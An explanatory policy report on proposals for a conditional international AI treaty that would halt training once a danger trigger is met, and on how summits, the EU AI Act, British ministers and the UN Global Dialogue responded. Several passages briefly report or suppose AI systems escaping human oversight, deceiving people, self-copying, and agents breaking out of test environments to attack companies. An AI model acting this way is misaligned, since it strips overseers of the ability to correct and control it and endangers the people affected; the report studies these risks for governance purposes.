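# How governments and the United Nations have responded to proposals for a conditional AI treaty

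## Conditional AI treaties and how to recognise a response to one

A conditional AI treaty is an international agreement whose main obligations begin only when a stated condition is met. States sign it in advance and agree on a trigger, an event or measurement that signals danger and activates the obligations, such as the development of an AI system that can do AI research without human help. Until the trigger occurs, companies may keep building more capable systems. Once it occurs, states must act, and in the best-known version they must halt unsafe training.

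Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published proposals for international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of them worry most about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. During the same period, governments held AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and in September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers commonly complain that many official initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

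Official texts share much of their vocabulary with the draft treaties. Both are full of thresholds, risks and safeguards, so a shared word proves little. Four questions help to tell whether a text has the working parts of a conditional treaty:

1. What triggers action?
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What must states then do?
4. Does the text bind them to do it?

A text can do well on one of these and fail on the rest. For instance, a declaration might mention intolerable risks without naming anyone to detect them. Each government would then make that judgment itself, mostly about its own companies.

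### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The proposal comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, published it in Time on 15 November 2024. Under the plan, signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Barten proposed that AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, decide how close is too close because, he said, they know how to evaluate models and are independent of the mostly private laboratories.

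Scholefield and colleagues turned this into a list of provisions in March 2025. It starts with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that the parties choose in advance, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, and the chips are easier to monitor than software because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues treat the threshold as a first filter, and a developer whose model passes it only comes under oversight at this stage.

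Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the compute threshold. AI safety institutes would set it and revise it, since better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. The institutes could also add measures other than compute. Thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to define general-purpose models with systemic risk.

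The institutes or other public bodies test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They get "grey or white box" access, so they can examine some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors may check the developer's information security and risk management. Cloud companies report how much computation their customers use.

The institutes must then be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. If the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, states must ensure that development pauses. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Barten called this a proposal to pause AI when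 the institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. Human judgement therefore triggers the pause, and the compute count only determines whose models the institutes examine.

This wording doesn't cover the case where an institute is unconvinced that a model is safe but hasn't determined that it is dangerous. The developer will then argue that nobody has found an unacceptable risk, and its critics will answer that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable. A treaty would have to specify which side carries the burden of proof. The specialists whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss disagree on this. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that policymakers and the public would see a bad result as justifying a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, though they admit that nobody can yet supply it in full.

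The treaty is clear about who decides whether the risk is too high, but much less clear about how much risk is too much and how to measure it. Barten suggested in Time that laboratories could go on developing general AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000, which he described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 provisions contain no such number. As an example from another industry, Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor core below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can measure an AI model's risk of escaping control with anything like that precision, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

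States would enforce the pause. Verification, meaning checks by others that a state or company is keeping to what it agreed, would use customs and financial records, energy use, reports of chip sales and on-site inspections. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several other proposals, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

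### An invented case

Suppose that it is 2028 and that both the United States and China have joined the treaty. An American company, call it Alder, is training a model named Alder 5. The institutes have by now added a capability threshold, a level of ability chosen in advance as a trigger. A model crosses it when it completes, without help, half of a set of fifty AI research projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher a month. (Scholefield and colleagues do not prescribe this test. Their provisions leave room for it.)

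The case begins when Alder's cloud provider reports how much computation Alder has used. The total passes the compute threshold, so the American institute starts its audits while training continues. Private auditors inspect Alder's security and its procedures for handling risk. The institute's testers return at the agreed intervals, and on their third visit Alder 5 completes 27 of the 50 projects.

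Development can still continue at this stage, because under the 2025 provisions a high score is evidence, and the duty to pause begins only with a finding of unacceptable risk. Alder presents a safety case, arguing that the model runs on isolated machines and that staff review its work before anyone uses it. The institute judges the argument too weak and finds the risk unacceptable. The United States must then ensure that Alder stops developing the model, using whatever powers American law provides. China can look for signs of compliance in energy data and trade records, or through an inspection.

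The text leaves several questions unanswered after that. An American president would quickly notice one of them, which is whether a Chinese competitor whose model scores 24 would also have to stop training. Under the wording in Time, states halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once the danger is close, so China would probably have to stop its company too. Under the 2025 wording, the pause applies to the particular model that the institutes have judged, so the competitor may keep training until its own model fails.

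Disagreement between institutes is another weak point. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would need to recognise one another's results. Their provisions contain no rule for cases where the Chinese institute distrusts an American verdict. Such a dispute seems more likely over an American decision to clear Alder than over an American order to stop.

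Alder 5 already exists, and the provisions require a pause in development but do not mention running a finished model. If they allow Alder to keep using Alder 5 to design Alder 6, they allow what the capability threshold was meant to catch.

### Why wait for a trigger?

Barten's reasons for waiting are partly political. PauseAI, an activist group, has proposed a treaty that would pause AI development globally. Barten wrote in *Time* that many people find this unpalatable because human-level AI may still be a long way off and the technology does a lot of good in the meantime. He also thought a single breakthrough could bring human-level AI within months, so he wanted the rules in place beforehand. He took the form of the commitment from a policy paper that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published in *Science* in 2024. They recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect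 if particular dangerous capabilities appear in frontier systems.

The Observatory made the argument more briefly in a 2025 South China Morning Post article, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to restrain its own companies while the other races ahead, and a treaty restrains both together. Nobody knows whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, but governments can sign a conditional treaty without knowing. A government that thinks the danger is remote should expect to give up little by signing, and one that thinks it is close gets a promise from its rival.

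This works best while the condition looks distant. In November 2024 Barten wrote that all existing AI was far below the level of concern and that the treaty would leave it untouched. By the autumn of 2026 that was less certain. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts how incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended, led the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to call for regulation that would slow the training of new models. After such incidents, a government signing in late 2026 would have had to consider the possibility of an early pause, although the incidents do not show that any model is close to escaping control permanently.

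The most direct criticism of the conditional design comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who are more worried than Barten. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting to pause later. Nobody has a reliable method for predicting when a system will develop dangerous abilities, they argue, so a treaty that takes effect only after warning signs appear may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires more invasive measures. Meanwhile, chips spread and become harder to track. In a talk some months earlier, *What Would it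 Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

The objection is a strong one against the treaty as drafted, because Alder's engineers had to build Alder 5 before anyone could find out that it crossed the threshold. Testing during training helps, and the institutes could set the threshold well below the point of danger. But each of these measures brings the halt nearer, along with the political difficulties that the condition was meant to postpone. A threshold that today's models already exceed would amount to an immediate ban. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The choice between the two approaches depends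 largely on whether one is more worried about a treaty that takes effect too late or one that nobody signs.

### Proposals that prohibit from the start

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted articles under which states would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright. The 10²⁴ threshold defines which systems are illegal and is not a conditional trigger, because nothing further has to happen before the ban applies. The ban extends to possession and use, so on a literal reading it would take a model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, out of service on the day the treaty entered into force. The draft does set a condition for ending the moratorium, which an international agency may lift once it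 has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

MIRI's agreement has the same order of events. New training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal from the start, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues also restrict research, because the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, on the estimate they cite, so a cap on chips alone would not stop abilities from advancing. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and suggest that states might lift it after, among other things, years of demonstrated success in getting AI systems to do what people intend. In October 2026, according to Nautilus, more than two dozen researchers proposed another unconditional route, a pause of about ten years built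 into the hardware. Manufacturers would make chips that run existing models but cannot practically train new ones.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaigns for prohibitions that, unlike those in a conditional treaty, apply from the outset, whatever level of capability the technology has reached. Its organisers define red lines as bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Examples include letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, or developing systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. In its launch release of 22 September 2025, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, the campaign said governments should agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. By July 2026 it counted more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations. It endorses no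 particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The distinction between red lines and conditional commitments is not always clear in practice. The campaign's organisers cite as a precedent a conditional promise by OpenAI to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A government that supports "red lines" may therefore mean bans or triggers, or may not have decided, so its position has to be judged from the text.

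### What counts as a response

A direct reply names a proposal and answers it. For example, a minister might tell parliament that the government has considered the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and will not pursue it. Such replies are the easiest evidence to interpret, if the speaker represents the government.

Governments can also adopt the same idea without naming its source. Such a response can be recognised by its mechanism, which combines an agreed danger sign, someone to detect it, and a duty that follows. Resemblance alone does not establish influence, because the idea has several sources. Barten credited the *Science* paper, and Wagman (2026) argued for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. An official text with a trigger shows that a government finds the design acceptable, but it is usually impossible to establish whether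 anyone there had read the Observatory's paper.

A substitute addresses some of the same concerns by other means, such as a scientific panel, an emergency hotline, or a body for cooperation like the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in July 2025. The four questions are most useful for this kind of response. A hotline may have a trigger, such as a serious incident, but it only obliges governments to communicate, not to stop training AI systems. A substitute is not necessarily a refusal, though. Miotti's own treaty includes a hotline between leaders, so a government that sets one up may have rejected the rest of the treaty or may have started with the easiest part.

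Silence is the hardest response to interpret, and it does not prove rejection. Officials may never have seen the proposal, or the meeting may have had no mandate to discuss it. If the text needed everyone's consent, a paragraph may have been removed because one delegation objected. Governments also keep quiet about things they are negotiating in private. Silence is more informative when the subject was clearly under discussion, for instance when a draft contained a threshold and the final version does not. Even then, the deletion shows that the negotiators failed to agree, but not which of them objected.

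### What binds a state

Treaties are the strongest texts in which a response can appear. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying it after signature. Miotti's draft enters into force sixty days after the second ratification, and a party may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Two small countries with no AI industry could therefore bring it into force, and it would be legally binding without covering any frontier laboratory. A treaty can also require little of the states it binds. Framework conventions, such as the 1992 climate convention, begin with general commitments and leave specific duties to later protocols.

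Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, they do not oblige members to act, but they carry political weight, particularly when nearly every state votes in favour, and can lead to a treaty. The organisers of the Global Call suggested a non-binding resolution that would welcome red lines and invite negotiations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, but it must adopt them by vote, and its debates alone create no obligations.

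Leaders' statements, such as the call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, are political promises. Signatories stake their reputations on them, but a successor in office can drop them without breaking the law. A chairs' summary is even weaker evidence of what governments accept, because the chairs of a meeting write it on their own authority to record what they heard, whereas states bargain over and adopt a negotiated outcome. A chairs' summary may mention a threshold for halting AI training even if only one delegation, rather than forty, asked for it.

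## Risk thresholds at the AI summits and in parliamentary answers

At the AI summits, governments came closest to agreeing on a trigger in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 states planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris nine months later. Neither the Paris declaration nor the 2026 New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds. Over the same years, the European Union put a compute threshold into binding law, which suggests that governments can accept a trigger when it applies to companies and governments control it.

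### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating states, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not say what level of capability would be too dangerous.

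South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten states and the EU signed a declaration on the first day (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The pledge on thresholds is in a separate text from the second day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

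The EU signed, and so did 27 states:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea

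Chinese officials joined the discussions on safety, but China is not among the signatories that the UK government listed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Barten's treaty needs the United States and China most, and only the United States accepted the pledge.

Ministers gave two examples of a severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit permission. The second example is very close to loss of control, the main concern behind the proposed treaty, so more than two dozen governments had already put that danger in writing in May 2024.

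However, the ministers' threshold was for risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so it would mark which models need safeguards. A model well past it could still go on sale if its developer had added enough protection. The ministers did not mention stopping work, and a conditional treaty would need a second threshold, at which work has to stop because no available safeguard is good enough.

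The ministers also did not say who would decide whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Their safety institutes would share evaluation datasets and work on common testing guidelines, which is useful preparation, but no institute received the power to make that decision. The ministers recognised a role for themselves in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that this part of the text did not apply to it.

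The British government's press release described the result in stronger terms than the ministers' statement did. It said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement, they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, and producing proposals is only an ambition. States undertook to do some work by a certain date, but completing it would not automatically lead to further action.

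### What the companies undertook

At the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together on where risks become severe. The companies' part is set out in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 firms had accepted the day before. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the firms, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government did not join the ministerial statement. More organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

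These commitments work much more like a conditional agreement than anything the ministers signed. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It monitors how close its models are to those thresholds and continues developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

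The commitments therefore include a threshold and a duty to stop, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. Outsiders such as governments and independent testers may contribute to the assessment "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, so a company nearing its threshold during a commercial race can revise it.

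One clause said that company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the companies' home governments are party, but there was little for it to refer to. If the states had put common thresholds into an agreement, the clause would have tied the companies' thresholds to an external standard.

Several people who welcomed the commitments saw this gap. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned by the summits, was pleased that companies had promised to halt dangerous models, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary promise. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, wanted thresholds that were interoperable between companies and countries. They would not be interoperable if a Chinese institute refused to accept an American verdict on Alder 5. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, praised the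 companies for agreeing to set "red lines", meaning risk thresholds.

The companies at least had drafts to work from. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released. Each company had written its own version, but all three include commitments to assess whether models are approaching dangerous capability thresholds. The dangers they cover include automated AI research, the capability that the Alder example depends on.

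### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it an Action Summit instead of a safety summit. Its main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but they did not adopt any risk thresholds or set a new date for adopting them. The EU's member states had unanimously backed the EU's endorsement of the statement days earlier. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels the text an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

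Judging by the summit declarations, the states did not deliver what they had planned at Seoul. None of the declarations included proposals, and the ministers' deadline passed without a public explanation. Officials may have prepared proposals that never reached the final texts. Because the pledge was only to develop proposals "for consideration", an unpublished draft might technically have met it.

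The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, objected to restrictions in general, which he thought would paralyse a promising technology, and complained of "hand-wringing about safety". In a letter to a fellow peer, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that her government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Neither Vance nor Twycross mentioned the missing thresholds in these explanations.

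France had been moving in this direction for some time. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that it began planning the summit well before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so American pressure cannot fully explain the change. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, and argued in a joint paper for voluntary self-regulation so that European firms could compete in the "global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed that the EU rules cover such models. Kraus connects the reversal with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former French digital minister. This is his interpretation of French policy, and the joint paper concerned EU law rather than the summit. But a government that wanted to protect a new national champion had little reason to devote its summit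 to thresholds at which that company might have to stop.

More broadly, Kraus argues that democracies were retreating from safety altogether. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus fears that governments will lack institutions, trust or time if a serious danger appears. He also acknowledges that rules written later can fit the technology better and that burdensome rules might help China.

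Much of this evidence concerns changes in wording, which can be a misleading guide to what governments are doing. The British institute kept testing frontier models under its new name, and Kraus lists continuing work on standards, joint testing and scientific reports. His argument is stronger on thresholds. Governments had set themselves a specific task with a deadline, then held a summit at which the task was not visibly addressed. Testing can continue without any agreement on what anyone must do after a bad result.

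The declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, asked for less and drew many more signatures. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Indian embassy in Belgrade later published the full declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) with a list of 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

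The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also welcomed a voluntary, non-binding shared library of tools and benchmarks. The text sets no thresholds and does not mention systems that evade oversight. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

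Twenty-five of the 27 states that had pledged at Seoul to develop risk thresholds endorsed this declaration (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list). Endorsing it did not require them to renounce that pledge, and a summit devoted to development and access to AI was perhaps an unlikely place to revive it. The United States, which had rejected the Paris text, and China, which had not signed at Seoul, both accepted the declaration, in which every specific measure was voluntary. A conditional treaty would need both countries to agree on thresholds, which were no longer on the summit agenda.

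### A compute trigger in European law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does contain an agreed threshold, despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy in the final negotiations. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below that line, and a model trained with three times as much computation would be above it.

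The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as technology advances. The Observatory's treaty similarly uses compute to start the process.

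Four duties follow under Article 55. The developer must:

1. evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. track serious incidents and report them;
4. protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

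None of these duties requires a company to stop training. If a model raises serious concern, the Commission can demand safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. It has little power over a company that trains a dangerous model in Texas and never offers it in Europe. That would be a fatal weakness in a treaty against loss of control, since the single market's borders would not stop an escaped model.

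Kraus questions rules that require a single test after a model passes a compute threshold, because they assume that training ends before use begins, and future systems may keep improving while people use them. The Act avoids part of this problem because its duty to assess and reduce risks continues after release. Its count of training compute is more vulnerable, since a developer may get large gains from methods that add little to the total.

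The EU could legislate because, unlike the Seoul ministers, it already had a court, a regulator, and a market that companies do not want to leave. A threshold was also easier for the EU to accept because most of the models above 10²⁵ were likely to be foreign. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Europe's acceptance of a trigger is good evidence that a compute threshold can work as law, but weaker evidence about what Washington or Beijing would accept for the companies they rely on.

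### What British ministers answered

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have asked ministers directly about superintelligence. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, said in a written answer on 3 December 2025 that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the Lords, repeated his answer word for word (UK Parliament, a second page titled *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so this was evidently the government's agreed position. Neither minister had been asked about a treaty.

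On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate in the Lords by calling for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He answered those who thought agreement impossible by citing a nuclear treaty concluded during the Cold War and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which over 98% of nations have ratified, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

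Lloyd's reply, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), is well over a thousand words long and does not use the word "moratorium". She agreed that AI must remain controllable and that global coordination was necessary. Britain's institute, she said, had already tested more than 30 models, was tracking abilities that might help AI evade control, and coordinated an international network on evaluation. She was "unable to speculate" on new legislation, and concluded that Britain should lead in developing and deploying AI as well as in managing its risks, because "this is the way that will keep us safest of all".

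Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a dismissal. That seems fair, since the minister had just heard a debate on a moratorium and answered with research funding and growth zones instead of supporting one. But a moratorium is a larger request than a conditional treaty because it would begin at once, so her answer doesn't show what the government would have said about a halt that might never be needed.

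The next exchange, on 23 June 2026, concerned binding rules in general. A peer asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed almost two years earlier, and whether it was time to champion binding international obligations. The minister replied, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion in applying it. She gave no date for ratification and did not address the second question. When another peer suggested international rules graded by risk, as for atomic energy, she preferred to keep collaborating in existing forums and to stay "agile and nimble".

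Some politicians outside the government went further. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A tripwire is close to a trigger in the sense used here. The department responded to the wider campaign by saying that Britain already regulated AI.

In the late summer or early autumn of 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that would ban the development and use of superintelligent AI in Britain and let the government restrict its "precursors". The bill would also require ministers to seek a global ban, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that the bill lacked government backing and that bills from individual members rarely become law. The article also reports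 that the government had recently rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. Narayan, now in the Cabinet, was asked whether Britain would join calls for greater international coordination on AI security. In LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he said that "of course we have to work internationally" and that Britain would go further by itself where it had to. His answer was friendlier than Lloyd's in January but hardly more specific.

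On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it, a view he attributed, with some uncertainty, to the AI Security Institute. He said the prospect of AI building better models without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, and he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

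In ten months the British government went from avoiding a question about an international agreement to proposing one. The compact would need the support of both the United States and China, which are G20 members. Burnham described its purpose as human control "at every level" of AI development. Either a conditional treaty or another declaration like the one in New Delhi could serve that aim, and he had a year to decide between them.

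## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

All 193 members of the United Nations can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whereas the hosts of the AI summits chose whom to invite. UN members created the forum in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate lets governments discuss a trigger for halting AI training but not negotiate a treaty containing one. The most they can agree on is a set of "common understandings" in 2027.

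Red lines came up at the Geneva meeting, but the Co-Chairs did not list them among the areas where they saw views converging. Four months later, the United States and the European Union opposed a Russian draft resolution about the Dialogue when it was put to a vote.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The forum originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on internet access, data and AI. UN members adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to set up an international scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the details to later negotiations. The negotiations began in January 2025, and by 12 May delegations had gone through the first full draft five times, according to the timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

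The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to a UN press release, Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, called it a "balanced and forward-looking foundation", and the EU's representative welcomed the consensus. The United States did not ask for a vote, although it was apparently willing to oppose a resolution alone. That same morning, it cast the only vote against another resolution, on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

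### What the mandate allows

Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions on AI governance. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides within and between countries. The resolution lists seven themes:

- the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
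- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"
- open-source software, open data and open models

A government could discuss a trigger under the topics of safe systems or human oversight. It could also propose a separate discussion, because the word "including" before the list of topics means that the list is not exhaustive.

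The negotiators put most of their effort into themes other than safe systems. In a draft that the UN (2025) published in June, the capacity theme was only the words "capacity gaps". By August it had grown to about forty words, on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries. The negotiators also added a theme on open models, but left the wording on safe systems unchanged.

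The negotiators also narrowed the Dialogue's scope. In the June draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. A July draft from the UN (2025) limited all work of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and the final resolution kept this limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, so the Dialogue could discuss at most part of it.

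The exclusion covers AI "for military purposes", so delegations could still discuss a general-purpose model that a company trains for ordinary customers, like Alder 5 in the invented case. If the American defence department then took over the training run, a delegation could object that the model was now outside the forum's remit. Governments could therefore get around a halt agreed within these limits by putting training under military control.

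Under the resolution, two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each year's meeting. In 2027 they must also hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Assembly will use these understandings in its review of the Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. Negotiators added the consultations after the June 2025 draft, which provided only for a chapter on AI governance in the review.

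That step offers the best chance to introduce a trigger. Governments could agree, for instance, that common capability thresholds for frontier AI are a priority. Ministers in Seoul took roughly that position in May 2024, but this time China would be taking part. Setting a threshold and requiring states to halt training above it would go well beyond naming a priority, and the resolution gives the consultations no power to create legal obligations.

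A treaty would need a separate mandate, which the General Assembly could grant during the review or at any other time. During the review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue on their current terms.

The format isn't suited to treaty negotiations either. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside other UN conferences. Companies, academics and campaigners take part as well as governments. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, describes it as a discussion forum in *UN AI Governance*.

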